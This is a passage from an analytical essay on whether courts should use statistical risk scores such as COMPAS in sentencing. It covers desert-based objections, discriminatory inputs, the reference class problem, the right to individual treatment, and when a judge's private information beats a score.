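A defendant who wants to prove undue influence faces a demanding standard. The Wisconsin Court of Appeals' *State v. Alfonzo Morales* (2025), which concerned a defendant's silence and not a risk score, restates the state's general rule that the transcript must contain clear and convincing evidence that an improper factor was "the sole cause of a harsher sentence". If courts apply that rule to scores, the offender in the example above cannot meet it, because his record was always another cause. Vermont's Supreme Court was less willing to assume that evidence made no difference in a 2026 case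 where a court had ordered a psychosexual evaluation but never received it. According to Defend Youth Rights' *State v. Lin* (2026), it ordered a new sentencing because it could not say that the sentence would have been the same with the evaluation.

Appeal courts are better at catching judges who give no reasons. Colorado Politics' *Appeals court finds Jeffco judge imposed lifetime sex offender registration on man* (2025) describes a judge who had sent a man to prison but put off deciding whether he was a "sexually violent predator" until she received an assessment, which gave him a very high risk score. An hour after officials filed it, she wrote that he met the criteria "based on the attached assessment". Three appeal judges unanimously found that she had not explained why. The ruling concerned a registration label, not the length of a sentence, but court records are unlikely to show reliance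 on a score much more clearly. A judge who had added two sentences about the man's history might have relied on the score just as much without the record showing it.

A better way to test whether a score affected a particular offender's sentence would be for judges to write down a provisional sentence before they see the score, then record any change. Experiments and comparisons of sentences before and after a court adopts a tool can show only whether scores influence judges on average.

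### Like any other evidence?

Slobogin's complaint about Loomis is that Wisconsin should have tested the tool first, which implies that careful weighing can't make up for a bad instrument. The Iowa justices quoted his principle that the methods behind a risk assessment must be "legally germane, accurate, and fairly applied". EPIC's *Wisconsin Supreme Court Upholds Use of Sentencing Algorithms, But Recognizes Risks* (2016) reports a different criticism of Loomis from the law professor Danielle Citron, who warned that people tend to rely on automated decisions even when they suspect a malfunction. If she is right, a page of warnings may do little to reduce that reliance.

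The best reply is that judges already handle all contested evidence this way. They read a psychologist's opinion, a victim's letter and a mother's plea for her son, none of which they fully trust, and appeal courts don't ask how many months each added or removed. Indiana's justices presumed that trial judges could give scores "proper consideration and appropriate weight", and the judge in Martin's case discounted an assessment she couldn't understand. It would be odd to trust judges to weigh rumours about a man's character, as in Williams, but not a tested statistic.

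Judges can discount ordinary evidence because they know roughly how it goes wrong. They know that a defendant's mother is likely to exaggerate, and a judge who has read forty reports by the same probation officer knows whether that officer is harsh. The defence can also question a psychologist about how she reached her opinion. Judges should weigh a risk score like other evidence only where the defence can examine how it was calculated. Virginia publishes its worksheets, so a lawyer there can show the judge how much of the total comes from her client's age. Neither the lawyer nor the judge can work that out for a COMPAS score.

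## Whether punishment should depend on predicted risk

In 2013 a Wisconsin court convicted Paul Zilly of stealing a push lawnmower and some tools. The prosecution and defence had agreed on a year in county jail, followed by supervision. The judge read Zilly's COMPAS risk assessment, found it "about as bad as it could be", rejected the agreement, and sentenced him to two years in state prison and three years of supervision.

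Even if the forecast was right and Zilly was certain to steal again, it isn't obvious that he should have served the second year. People who think a sentence should prevent future theft will probably support the extra year. Those who think it should punish the theft already committed will oppose it, and would do so just as firmly if the forecast came from the judge's own experience.

### The crime already committed

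The legal philosopher Andrew von Hirsch defended the second view in *Past or Future Crimes* (1985). He argued that punishment expresses blame and a longer term expresses more of it, so two people who are equally to blame for equally serious crimes should get equally severe sentences. If one burglar gets two years and another gets four because he is judged more likely to reoffend, the court has condemned the second man far more strongly for the same crime.

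Castro, Rubel and Schwartz (2024), in *Does predictive sentencing make sense?*, discuss Zilly's case and add a simpler one. The police catch a driver speeding, and he is likely to speed again. That likelihood doesn't make the trip he just finished more dangerous. It doesn't necessarily make him more blameworthy either, since it might come from a brain lesion he doesn't know about. In their view, the law punishes people for what they did and not for what they are like, even if a man with a bad character perhaps deserves to be worse off.

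Previous convictions are a harder case, because many people think that a third burglary deserves more punishment than a first. Scandinavian countries generally reject this view because the offender has already been punished for the earlier crimes (Tonry 2014, *Legal and Ethical Issues in the Prediction of Recidivism*). Under most American guidelines, a third or fourth conviction can bring a sentence two to four times as long as a first offender's. Anyone who accepts the Scandinavian reasoning has to object to much of ordinary American sentencing as well as to risk scores.

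Castro and colleagues think that extra prison time for high-risk offenders fails even to prevent crime. They rely on a 2017 review by David Roodman, whose best estimate was that more imprisonment in the United States has no net effect on crime. Prison stops people from committing crimes outside while they are there, but seems to make them more likely to offend afterwards. Roodman's estimate is an average, though, and a longer term could still prevent crime by the few people who offend most.

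### Harcourt's burglars

The law professor Bernard Harcourt argued in *Against Prediction* (2007) that basing punishment on predicted risk can increase crime even if the predictions are sound. In a hypothetical town, 300 of the 1,000 high-risk people and 450 of the 9,000 low-risk people commit a burglary each year. The courts then start giving high-risk burglars longer sentences and low-risk burglars shorter ones. If high-risk people have few other ways to make money, the longer sentences may deter only 20 of them. If the shorter sentences tempt another 90 low-risk people, the town will have 820 burglars a year instead of 750.

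The statistician Cosma Shalizi called Harcourt's argument a proof within its model, but said nobody knows how strongly real groups respond. Peter Moskos found it more intriguing as theory than as practice. *Looking at Prediction from an Economics Perspective* (2018) replied that statistical methods have no theoretical flaw if officials apply them properly, which presumably includes allowing for such responses. Roodman's review also poses a problem for Harcourt, because if longer sentences deter few people, shorter ones probably won't lead many more to offend.

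Harcourt's second objection, which he calls *The Ratchet Effect*, is that basing sentences on predicted risk can make a high-risk group look even riskier in later records. Longer terms can have this effect because they increase the group's share of the prison population and make it harder for its members to find work later. He worries particularly about Black Americans, whose longer criminal records partly reflect how the police have treated them.

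Tonry's last objection is that the apparent success of prediction has distorted people's idea of just punishment, because they begin with what a tool can measure and build their idea of justice around it. This is hard to test, but it fits a history Tonry recounts. When federal officials designed a score for parole decisions in 1973, they included education, employment and family ties. By 1991 they had removed all three because these facts would have kept Black prisoners in prison longer, even though this weakened the predictions. Tonry complains that designers of later instruments have put such facts back with little discussion.

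### Points for being poor

The law professor Starr (2014), in *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination*, makes the fullest case against using those facts. Hardly any judge would announce a longer sentence because the defendant was poor or had left school early. Starr argues that a judge who relies on a score containing those items does much the same thing in scientific language. Her figures for Missouri, where a lower score meant a worse risk, show how much the items could matter:

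| Fact about the defendant | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Unemployed and without a high school diploma, compared with an employed graduate | 3 |
| Under 22, compared with over 45 | 3 |
| Has been in prison before | 1 |
| Has had parole or probation revoked | 1 |
| Has escaped from prison | 1 |
| Type and seriousness of the current crime | 0 |

Someone with every item in the criminal record section of the scale lost eight points, while a young, unemployed dropout with a clean record lost six.

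Other instruments use more of a person's background. The Level of Service Inventory-Revised gives a worse rating to someone whose parents had criminal records, and COMPAS includes questions about high school grades and the chances of finding work above the minimum wage. Starr generally supports using data in sentencing, but objects to using demographic, economic, family and neighbourhood facts to decide whether someone goes to prison and for how long. She thinks this violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and argues that these facts add little accuracy. Tonry adds that marriage, education and steady work are lawful choices, and that an artist with barely enough money to live on has done nothing that a court should punish.

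One reply is that judges who sentence by knowledge of the person have always counted jobs and families too. The Supreme Court thought that Jason Pepper's job, college grades and marriage could count in his favour. If a job shortens one man's sentence, a man without one serves longer by comparison. The best answer is probably that a judge could consider what the job meant in each case, whereas in Missouri a job earned everyone the same points, however they came by it. Pepper's job was evidence of what he had done with five years of freedom, and prison would have ended it.

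### Young offenders

Sawyer (2018), in *Breaking open the “black box”*, asks readers to imagine sentencing a 19-year-old woman whose friends talked her into stealing a car. 19-year-olds are impulsive and easily led, which makes her less blameworthy but also more likely to reoffend. Judges disagree about which matters more. Stevenson and Slobogin (2018), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, cite a review of about 60 studies, of which 57% found that older offenders got shorter sentences and 40% found that they got longer ones.

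A judge can weigh the two effects if she can see both. The owner of the COMPAS violence score does not disclose how much a defendant's age affects it, so Stevenson and Slobogin set out to estimate this. They used the scores of 4,020 defendants in Broward County, Florida, which the news organisation ProPublica had obtained through a public records request and matched to the defendants' ages, charges, criminal records, race and gender. Stevenson and Slobogin added state data on past imprisonment. These were bail cases, but the study was about how the score works, not how judges used it.

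In a regression analysis, age alone explained 57% of the variation in scores. The current charge and the whole criminal record, including juvenile arrests and past imprisonment, together explained only about 20%. Adding age to a model that already included everything else explained a further 48% of the variation, and no other factor added more than 5%. On average, 18-year-olds scored twice as high as 40-year-olds. Age mattered less to the general reoffending score, where it explained 27% of the variation by itself.

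The 57% refers to differences in scores among defendants, not to the share of any one person's score that comes from age. Some of it may reflect unemployment, which is more common among the young and was missing from the data. Either way, teenagers will tend to get high scores. Several published instruments also weight youth heavily. On Virginia's worksheets for fraud and larceny, being 18 instead of 50 added 21 points, while having three or more adult felony convictions added 15.

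Stevenson and Slobogin illustrate the problem with two invented defendants. James is 18 and is charged with possessing marijuana. He has a similar charge pending and has missed court once. Carl is 40 and is charged with aggravated assault. He has convictions for armed robbery and selling cocaine, and has spent two years in prison. The two could easily receive the same violence score, and the forecast might be right for both.

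Carl's score comes mostly from what he has done, which counts against him whether the judge is thinking about blame or danger. James's comes mostly from his youth, which should make him less to blame. But the judge sees the same "high risk" label on both reports. She may take it as a sign of bad character in James and blame him more, without realising that she is holding his youth against him.

In Huckaby v. Florida (1977), the Florida Supreme Court caught a similar mistake. The trial judge accepted that Huckaby's mental illness reduced his blame for a murder, but sentenced him to death partly because the killing was so gruesome. The Supreme Court reversed the sentence because, as far as the record showed, the killing was gruesome because of his illness. The court could spot the contradiction because it could see both facts, which an appeal court cannot do from a COMPAS score.

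Stevenson and Slobogin suggest listing the three most influential facts beside each score, which for James would be his age, the pending charge and the missed court date. This seems easy and sensible, especially as only 29% of Virginia judges in one survey said they were very familiar with their state's instrument. Some judges evidently manage without it, since Virginia judges have often been lenient with young offenders whom the instrument rated as risky. Even a judge who knows exactly which facts produced the score must still decide how much weight to give James's youth as an excuse and how much as a sign of risk.

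Childhood abuse presents the same difficulty as addiction did in the case of the bank robber Brent Richards. The COMPAS questionnaire covers whether a parent had a drug problem and who brought up the defendant, so a childhood like Richards's could also increase a risk score.

### Letting risk decide within limits

Norval Morris proposed a compromise, limiting retributivism, which lets risk affect a sentence only within the range of punishments the offender deserves. Nobody can say whether a particular burglary deserves 24 months or 27, but most people would agree that ten years is too long. Morris wanted judges to start near the bottom of the range and go higher only for special reasons backed by evidence. In a later version, the law professor Richard Frase treats the upper limit as nearly absolute and the lower limit as very flexible.

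Morris thought that forecasts should seldom lengthen a sentence, because most people whom courts expected to be violent would not be. Tonry (2019), in *Predictions of dangerousness in sentencing*, estimates that even now, at best, three predictions of violence are wrong for every two that are correct. Slobogin is more willing to let prevention shape sentences, but has proposed principles to keep it from unduly undermining desert.

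Von Hirsch's objection still applies inside the range, because two equally blameworthy people can get different sentences. This matters more when the range is wide, since a difference of three months may be tolerable where three years is not. In the United States the upper limits are often too high to restrict sentences much. Eric Loomis faced up to 17½ years for fleeing an officer and taking a car without consent, and few people would say he could deserve that much. Castro and colleagues add that extra time within the range still needs some positive purpose, which it lacks if longer terms don't reduce crime.

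Many supporters of risk scores want to use them only to keep low-risk people out of prison, as the Model Penal Code recommends for offenders of unusually low risk. Virginia's scheme is defended on this ground, but Tonry calls the defence "a distinction without a difference", since sparing an older man prison because of his age means imprisoning a younger man because he is young. Tonry is right that the scheme treats the two men unequally, but if the younger man's sentence is no more than he deserves, imprisoning the older man too would remove the inequality without helping anyone.

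The choice of which offenders to spare from prison still needs defending. The legal scholar Christopher Lewis finds many of the usual objections to risk-based sentencing inconclusive, but thinks that reductions in imprisonment should go first to disadvantaged offenders, who often have the highest risk scores. *Judging Risk* found that judges vary greatly in how they use risk assessments, so a scheme meant to spare low-risk offenders may not spare many in practice.

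Supporters also point out that judges weighed dangerousness long before they had risk scores. Researchers were already developing statistical prediction tables for parole in the 1920s. This history is a good reply to critics who dislike statistics but accept a judge's hunches. It doesn't answer von Hirsch, whose argument applies to both. Starr doubts that a score simply replaces a rough guess with a better one, because she expects judges to give risk more weight once it looks scientific.

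### Choosing what to predict

Anyone who wants risk to affect sentences has to decide which risk. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* that the designers of risk tools make this choice for the courts, often without anyone noticing. In their account, a judge or parole board mainly wants to know whether someone will commit a violent crime, but arrests for violence are too rare to provide much data, so designers tend to predict arrest for almost any offence.

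Arrests also depend on the police. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite figures in which Black Americans made up 29% of drug arrests but an estimated 12.5% of people who used illegal drugs. An instrument could predict those arrests perfectly and still badly exaggerate racial differences in drug use. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai conclude that adjusting an instrument to treat racial groups more equally may make it worse at predicting arrests without making it worse at predicting crime. Their argument is convincing for drugs, but they extend it to violence, where the evidence is more disputed. Even Tonry accepts that rates of violent offending, as well as rates of arrest, differ by race.

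Even with perfect crime records, someone would have to choose which outcome a risk score predicts. Suppose one man has a 70% chance of shoplifting again, and another has a 5% chance of seriously injuring somebody. A score for any new crime ranks the shoplifter as the greater risk, while a score for violence probably ranks the shoplifter lower. Whoever picks the outcome therefore decides which harm the court should try hardest to prevent. The federal parole officials faced this choice too, and they stopped counting car theft and cheque fraud because counting them would have delayed release for many petty offenders.

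Designers must also decide what to assume about the sentence. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) explains the general problem in a study of language model forecasts in child welfare, health care and job training. An office deciding whether to investigate a report about a child needs to know how likely another report is if it does nothing. Its past records can be misleading because it investigated some of those families and may have changed what happened next.

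Starr had made a related complaint about sentencing in 2014. Instruments estimate how likely an offender is to commit another crime, but a judge needs to know how each possible sentence would change that likelihood. One burglar might have a 60% chance of reoffending whether he goes to prison or to a drug programme, while another has a 40% chance after prison and 15% after the programme. An ordinary score would probably rank the first man as riskier, though the judge's choice affects only the second man's chance of reoffending.

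### If the forecast were perfect

A risk score that was never wrong would remove some of these objections. Without false alarms, Morris would be much less reluctant to lengthen sentences for dangerous people. Von Hirsch's argument would be unaffected, because an offender who is certain to commit a burglary next year hasn't committed it yet. Starr could still say that judges can't tell from the forecast which sentence would prevent it. So research on accuracy, including the New York bail study, can't settle whether judges should punish people for their risk.

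Research on whether longer prison terms prevent crime could settle more of the dispute. If they prevented none, even among offenders with the highest risk scores, protecting the public would not justify them. If they prevented a great deal, people who believe sentences should match what offenders deserve would have to say how many extra burglaries they would accept to punish equal crimes equally, which experiments cannot determine.

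## Whether a statistic about a group can describe one offender

Someone can accept that risk should affect a sentence and still object to how a risk score measures it. Eric Loomis complained that his judge had relied on generalisations about other people, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court conceded that COMPAS identifies high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals.

Suppose an offender falls in a risk band where 60 out of 100 people reoffended. His lawyer might argue that the figure is too imprecise to apply to one man, that a probability, however precise, isn't knowledge of him, or that using it wrongs him because he has a right to be treated as an individual. Critics often treat these statistical, epistemic and moral objections as one, but they need different answers. More data would make the 60% estimate more precise but wouldn't address the objection about his rights.

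### A margin of error for one man

Researchers usually report a rate with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in 95% of samples. In 2007 a team led by the psychologist Stephen Hart tried to calculate such a range for a single person. In *Authors' reply*, a response to critics, Hart, Michie and Cooke (2007) pointed out that people use risk instruments to make life-and-death decisions about individuals, and asked how precise they are in individual cases.

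They used a formula that the statistician Edwin Wilson had published in 1927. It takes the rate in a sample and the number of people in it, and returns a range. To get a range for one person, they kept the group's rate and set the number of people to 1. For a rate of 60%, the formula gives these results:

| Number of people entered in the formula | 95% range around 60% |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 59% to 61% |
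| 100 | 50% to 69% |
| 1 | 8% to 96% |

Hart and colleagues took some of their figures from the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG), which sorts violent offenders into nine bands. In the middle band, 35% were violent again. They put the range around that figure at 27% to 44% for the group and 3% to 91% for an individual, and concluded that the results were "virtually meaningless" for individuals.

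The statisticians Imrey and Dawid (2015) reject the calculation completely in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*. Wilson's formula requires observed outcomes, and one person's outcome can only give a reoffending rate of 0% or 100%, not 60%. The formula also relies on an approximation that fails in tiny samples. For one person with a true risk of 20%, the supposed 95% range would contain that risk only 80% of the time. Their most important objection is that changing the sample size changes how much evidence there is about the group's rate, but doesn't produce an estimate of how one member differs from the rest.

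A pack of cards makes the mistake easier to see. The chance of drawing a card that isn't a diamond is exactly 75%, but Wilson's formula, applied to 75% and a sample of 1, gives a range of 12% to 99% for that chance. Nobody can be confident what the next card will be, even though the chance is known.

A later paper by Hart and Cooke used a different method on 90 men convicted of sexual crimes, 16 of whom reoffended in a similar way. The ranges were wide again, but Imrey and Dawid show that they were in fact ranges for groups of men with the same score. They were wide because the sample was small, and would narrow with more data.

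### What 60% can tell a judge

Imrey and Dawid describe two different groups that would both produce a reoffending rate of 60%. In one, every member has a 60% chance of reoffending. In the other, 60% of the members are certain to reoffend and 40% never will. If a researcher picks two people at random from either group and follows them, the chance that both reoffend is 36%, that only one does is 48%, and that neither does is 16%. No amount of data of this kind can therefore distinguish the two groups.

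Telling the groups apart would require observing the same people repeatedly. Doctors can do this with migraines or epileptic seizures, and one research team did something similar for violence by interviewing 132 people with mental illness every week. But a court will not release the same person repeatedly to measure how often he offends.

Imrey and Dawid therefore call the 60% an *individualised* risk, meaning the average among people who share the offender's recorded facts. His *individual* risk may be higher or lower, and the instrument's data can't show by how much. Hart and colleagues were right that the score leaves this difference unknown, but wrong to think they had measured it.

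How much effort a judge should put into learning about an offender depends partly on how much people in the same risk band differ. If everyone in a band with a 60% reoffending rate has a 60% chance of reoffending, nothing more she learns will improve her forecast. If the band mixes people who are certain to reoffend with people who never will, a judge who could tell them apart would make no mistakes. The truth is probably somewhere in between, but the score can't show where. Until she knows more, 60% is still the best estimate for each member.

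Imrey and Dawid think courts can benefit from scores without anything more precise. If judges can distinguish groups with high rates of violence from groups with low rates, they can prevent more violence and lock up fewer harmless people, even though nobody will know exactly who benefited. That is a good reason for a legislature to adopt an instrument, but a weaker answer to a man who asks why he in particular should serve another year.

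### Which hundred people?

The 60% also depends on which people the offender is compared with. Suppose he is 23 and has held a job for a year, and the records of the 100 people in his band look like this:

| Comparison group | People | Reoffended | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the band | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Those with a steady job | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| Those under 25 | 25 | 20 | 80% |
| Those under 25 with a steady job | 4 | 2 | 50% |

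He belongs to all four groups, and all four rates are correct. The last group resembles him most but has only four people, and by Wilson's formula, its true rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 85%. Adding one or two more facts about him might leave nobody to compare him with. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*.

Most instruments avoid this problem by assuming that a fact adds the same number of points whatever else is true of the person. Designers can then use data on young men without jobs and older men with jobs to estimate the risk for young men with jobs. This assumption is often sensible but may be wrong for a particular combination of facts. Designers also choose different facts, so two instruments can disagree about the same man. Imrey and Dawid accept that there may be no objective reason to prefer one instrument over the other.

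Of the 618 offenders in the VRAG study, 192 (31%) were violent again. In the second-highest of the nine bands, 22 of 29 (76%) were. Hart and colleagues argued that the nine bands amounted to only three distinct groups, and in their top group 31 of 38 (82%) were violent again. A man in the second-highest band could therefore be given a risk of 31%, 76% or 82% for the same answers, depending on which group is used.

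This doesn't make the choice arbitrary. The 76% is a better guide than the 31% because it is based on more facts that are known to matter. A reasonable rule is to use the narrowest group that still contains plenty of people, but somebody has to decide how many is enough.

The philosopher Jorgensen, in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, discusses a sentencing in which the comparison group was crucial. Charles Shonubi had smuggled heroin into the United States eight times, but officers had seized only one load. The sentencing court estimated the total by multiplying that load by eight, and an appeal court sent the case back for lack of specific evidence. Prosecutors then produced figures on other smugglers who used the same method and were caught at the same airport. In 1997 the appeal court rejected those too, because they concerned drug trafficking in general "and not ... Shonubi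 specifically".

The court could reasonably ask for better evidence of how much Shonubi had carried, because the crimes had already happened and a witness or a ledger might have revealed the amount. No such evidence exists for what a burglar will do next year. If courts required specific evidence of future crimes, they would have to give up all forecasts, including the judge's own.

### A judge's experience is also a record

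Binns (2018), in *Imagining Data, Between Laplace’s Demon and the Rule of Succession*, explains the epistemic complaint with two ideas from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Laplace imagined an intellect that knew the position of every atom and every law of nature, and could therefore foresee everything. He also gave a rule for estimating a chance from past observations alone. If something has happened s times out of n, the chance that it happens next time is:

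(s + 1) / (n + 2)

For the band of 100 people, this gives 61/102, or just under 60%. Laplace used the rule to calculate the probability that the sun would rise the next day, and got a figure close to 1 without using any astronomy.

Binns, a computer scientist, thinks people treat such modest predictions as if they came from an all-knowing intellect. A count of 60 reoffenders doesn't explain why any of them reoffended, so it can't show whether the next man has the same reasons. In an experiment Binns helped run, a participant made a similar objection when a computer refused an applicant a loan, saying of the applicant, "He isn't the same person."

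The complaint is right that a judge who has only the 60% figure knows very little about the man. The strongest reply builds on Slobogin's point that judges generalise too. Suppose a judge thinks an offender will stay out of trouble because he has a new baby and wept when he apologised. She can think this only because she believes that new fathers, or people who weep, tend to do better. Like the statistic, her experience comes from past cases, but nobody has counted them or recorded how they turned out, and she may have learned the outcome only when someone came back to her court.

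Liu and Liang (2020) make a similar point about evidence in general. Hearing one person call another "sweetie" is a reason to think they are a couple only because people who aren't couples seldom talk that way, even though it seems to be evidence about those two people in particular.

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer based a defence of generalisation on this idea in his book *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes*. In the Harvard Gazette's *Schauer* (2003), he defends laws against owning pit bulls on the ground that the breed is more likely to attack, even though many pit bulls never will. Testing each dog would still involve generalising, because an inspector who calls a dog dangerous after it attacks a child-sized doll is assuming that dogs that attack dolls tend to attack children.

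Schauer distinguishes generalisations supported by evidence from spurious ones, such as the belief that Capricorns are self-confident. He thinks a sound generalisation can be fairer than an official's personal assessment, because the official may rely on much worse predictors. But he doesn't approve of every accurate generalisation. He worries that airport staff would give too much weight to a passenger's ethnicity because it is easier to see than a one-way ticket paid for in cash.

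The reply works well against anyone who trusts a judge's forecasts because they are about the individual, but it doesn't show that judges and scores forecast equally well. A stated rate is easier to check, while a judge can explain why she thinks a case is different and change her mind if someone shows her that it isn't.

The reply also does not apply to everything a judge knows. When she finds that older friends bullied an 18-year-old into a burglary, she uses general knowledge to decide which witnesses to believe, but her finding is about why this burglary happened. His blame depends on that reason, and would be the same even if no other 18-year-old had ever been bullied into a burglary.

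### The right to be treated as an individual

Even a judge who accepts that all forecasts generalise might think some generalisations are disrespectful. *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, by the law professor Eidelson, is mainly about race but gives a general account of what treating someone as an individual requires. Eidelson thinks people are individuals in the morally important sense because they make their own choices and, over time, partly shape their own characters. Judging a person without regard to those choices is like assessing a work of art while ignoring everything the artist did to the raw materials.

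Eidelson's account has two conditions. Anyone judging a person must give reasonable weight to relevant, reasonably available evidence of the choices that person has made, and predictions must leave room for the person to choose differently in future. Neither condition requires ignoring statistics. One of his examples of disrespect is rejecting a job applicant because of a criminal record despite obvious evidence of rehabilitation.

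Under Eidelson's standard, a judge could have considered a risk score when resentencing Jason Pepper, as long as she also took seriously how he had rebuilt his life. This is close to the courts' position that a score may be one factor among several. The standard's weakness is that it covers only "reasonably available" evidence. A defendant in jail with an overworked lawyer may have very little evidence of his choices to offer, so a judge could meet the standard while knowing almost nothing about him.

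Jorgensen thinks the right protects something else. She considers a right to personalised treatment, but a long questionnaire like COMPAS's can tailor its results more finely than a sentencing grid, and critics are no happier with it. She also considers the philosopher Antony Duff's view that the state must presume people harmless until their own conduct shows otherwise. That may explain why it is wrong to detain an innocent person because of a forecast, but at sentencing the offender's crime has already defeated the presumption.

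Her own proposal is that the state must be able to justify its procedures to each person subject to them, and must share the burdens and benefits of the law fairly. One man's burglary is no reason to impose extra costs on another man who resembles him. She therefore sets three conditions for using any fact as a predictor:

- People can deliberately control it.
- The public knows that officials use it, and can criticise or change the practice.
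- If using it imposes extra burdens that people can't avoid, the benefits to those same people must outweigh them.

Few existing instruments would pass. Pennsylvania's, for example, counts age and gender, which nobody controls. Jorgensen would also exclude education, income, neighbourhood and previous contact with the police. She doubts that the remaining facts would predict well enough to justify using them, and thinks financial crime is a more promising area.

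Her conditions help to explain why some generalisations in criminal law seem acceptable. In *Regulation by Generalization*, Schauer and Zeckhauser defend laws that punish acts which are harmless in themselves but are often signs of harmful ones. A law against taking large amounts of hidden cash abroad, for example, will catch some honest travellers, but anyone can read it and declare the money, whereas a man of 20 can't change his age.

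The condition about burdens is harder to accept. A longer sentence for a high-risk burglar mostly benefits the people he would have burgled, and they are individuals too. Jorgensen answers that a general fall in crime can't compensate a particular person for losing protection against the state. But whether the burglar has lost any protection depends on what he deserved. If the longer sentence is within what he deserves for his own burglary, as Norval Morris would require, it is less obvious that he is being punished for other people's crimes.

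In *Beyond “Fairness”*, Sabera builds on Jorgensen's work but goes further, arguing that punishing people on predictions violates the right however fair the instrument is. She appeals to negative retributivism, usually understood as the view that nobody may be punished more than they deserve. That limit alone seems to allow Morris's compromise, so her conclusion also requires the claim that prediction is the wrong kind of reason even below the limit.

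In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Binns (2022) describes a more demanding ideal, *individual justice*, which requires assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. Binns argues that only human judgement can serve this ideal. An algorithm must treat two people alike if their recorded facts are the same, whereas a person can look for a difference that nobody recorded.

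Taken literally, the ideal of individual justice rules out any forecast, whoever makes it. It is hard to follow even when assessing blame, because a judge who never compared cases would not know whether two years was a long sentence for a burglary. Binns recognises that individual justice has to coexist with consistency, and that people may examine some cases more closely than others. If a judge looks closely at one high-scoring offender but accepts the score for the next, the second can also complain of unequal treatment.

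### A fact without a box on the form

A man might have nine burglary convictions, all for crimes he committed with his older brother, who planned them and recently died. No risk questionnaire covers this. A designer who added a question about it would find too few similar men to work out how many points it was worth, and the next offender's unusual fact would probably be different. A judge can still see why the nine convictions may predict this man's future offending less well than usual. She relies on general beliefs about how brothers influence each other, but she doesn't need records of other burglars whose brothers have died.

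Although Imrey and Dawid criticise Hart and colleagues, they don't expect many people to insist that a judge ignore a physical disability or a brain lesion because the instrument doesn't record it. But they warn that people notice more easily when human judgement beats a formula than when it fails. The brother's death might matter less than the judge thinks, and whether such exceptions improve forecasts overall is an empirical question.

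An offender can choose differently from others in the group even if nothing unusual is found about them. All nine people in the VRAG's highest band were violent again, but Binns points out that even if everyone with a given set of features has acted one way, the next person with those features might not. When Imrey and Dawid fitted a curve to all nine bands, it put the rate for the highest band between 76% and 89%, so some people in that band would be expected not to be violent again.

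Dancy (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Equality*, worries that algorithms may treat people as predestined to commit crime because of experiences such as parental neglect or domestic violence. A score of 60% doesn't imply that anyone is predestined, but a judge who reads "high risk" as "bound to do it again" treats the offender as if he were. She could make the same mistake after reading about his childhood in a probation report.

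A judge can also expect something of an offender without predicting that he will do it. When she suspends a man's prison term and tells him she expects him to stay sober, she is holding him to a standard, even if she privately thinks he has only a 40% chance of meeting it. He can give her his word, and she can hold him to it later. A score can help her decide whether to take the risk, but it places no obligation on him. If she gives the same chance to everyone with a scored 60% risk of reoffending, though, she should expect about 60 in every 100 to reoffend, and prison might have spared some of their victims.

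## Whether what only the judge can see improves the decision

A judge may predict a man's reoffending more accurately if she knows something no risk questionnaire covers, such as that the brother who planned his burglaries has died. But his clothes or a frightening case she heard that morning may also influence her. Most research on whether judges do better or worse overall by considering what the questionnaires leave out comes from bail hearings, not sentencing.

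### Facts, private information and noise

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe what goes into a forecast with three letters. X stands for recorded facts, U for private information, and ε for noise, here meaning cues that reach the judge but carry little or no information. The instrument applies a fixed rule, f, and the judge forms her forecast in her own way, g:

instrument's forecast = f(X)

judge's forecast = g(X, U, ε)

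Having more information doesn't guarantee the judge a better forecast, because the noise comes with it. Suppose the score is well calibrated and the judge weighs X and U perfectly, but noise then pushes her forecast up or down at random. If the better forecast is the one with the smaller average squared error, it follows that she beats the score only when

(spread of true risk among people with the same score)² > (spread of her noise)²

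"True risk" means the chance of reoffending given both X and U, and "spread" means the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average. In a band where 50% of people reoffend, half might have something in their lives that lowers their chance to 40%, and the other half something that raises it to 60%. The spread is then 10 percentage points. The score gives everyone in the band a 50% chance. The judge does better than the score if noise typically shifts her forecasts by 5 points, but worse if it shifts them by 15.

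The judge could still benefit from what she knows by giving it less weight. Even with 15 points of noise, she would predict more accurately than the score if she moved only a third of the way from 50% towards her own figure. In this simple model, extra information does harm only when she gives it too much weight. Real judges can also misread the recorded facts, which makes it harder for them to predict better than the score.

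Imrey and Dawid explained that nobody can work out from an instrument's data how much people with the same score differ. Researchers therefore have to look at whether judges who act on private information get better results.

### How many legs are broken?

Meehl gives the example of a professor whose broken leg will keep him from going to the cinema, whatever a formula predicts. This is private information at its most useful, because an observer can easily confirm that the leg is broken, and that fact almost settles whether he will go.

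In court, the equivalent might be a burglar who can no longer walk after a stroke. Tears are much weaker evidence, because many defendants cry and some of them reoffend.

Suppose 1,000 men are in a risk band where 600 reoffend, so the best forecast from the score alone is that each man will reoffend. Twenty have had disabling strokes, and none of them reoffends. Another 180 seem to the judge to have changed, but they reoffend at the same rate as the other men who haven't had strokes.

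| Men the judge expects not to reoffend | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| None | 600 |
| The 20 disabled men | 620 |
| The 20 disabled men and the 180 who seem changed | 580 |

The judge is right about every disabled man, but her decisions are still less accurate overall than if she had followed the score. She could have made some mistakes without losing accuracy, since it would take about 89 false exceptions to cancel out the 20 real ones. In a band where 900 of the 1,000 reoffend, about 24 would be enough. A judge can therefore make exceptions fairly freely when the score is little better than a coin toss, but should be much stricter when it separates people well.

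### Sixty-two bail judges

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines how judges' exceptions turn out. Its data cover 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The law there required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again before the case ended. The researchers call either outcome misconduct.

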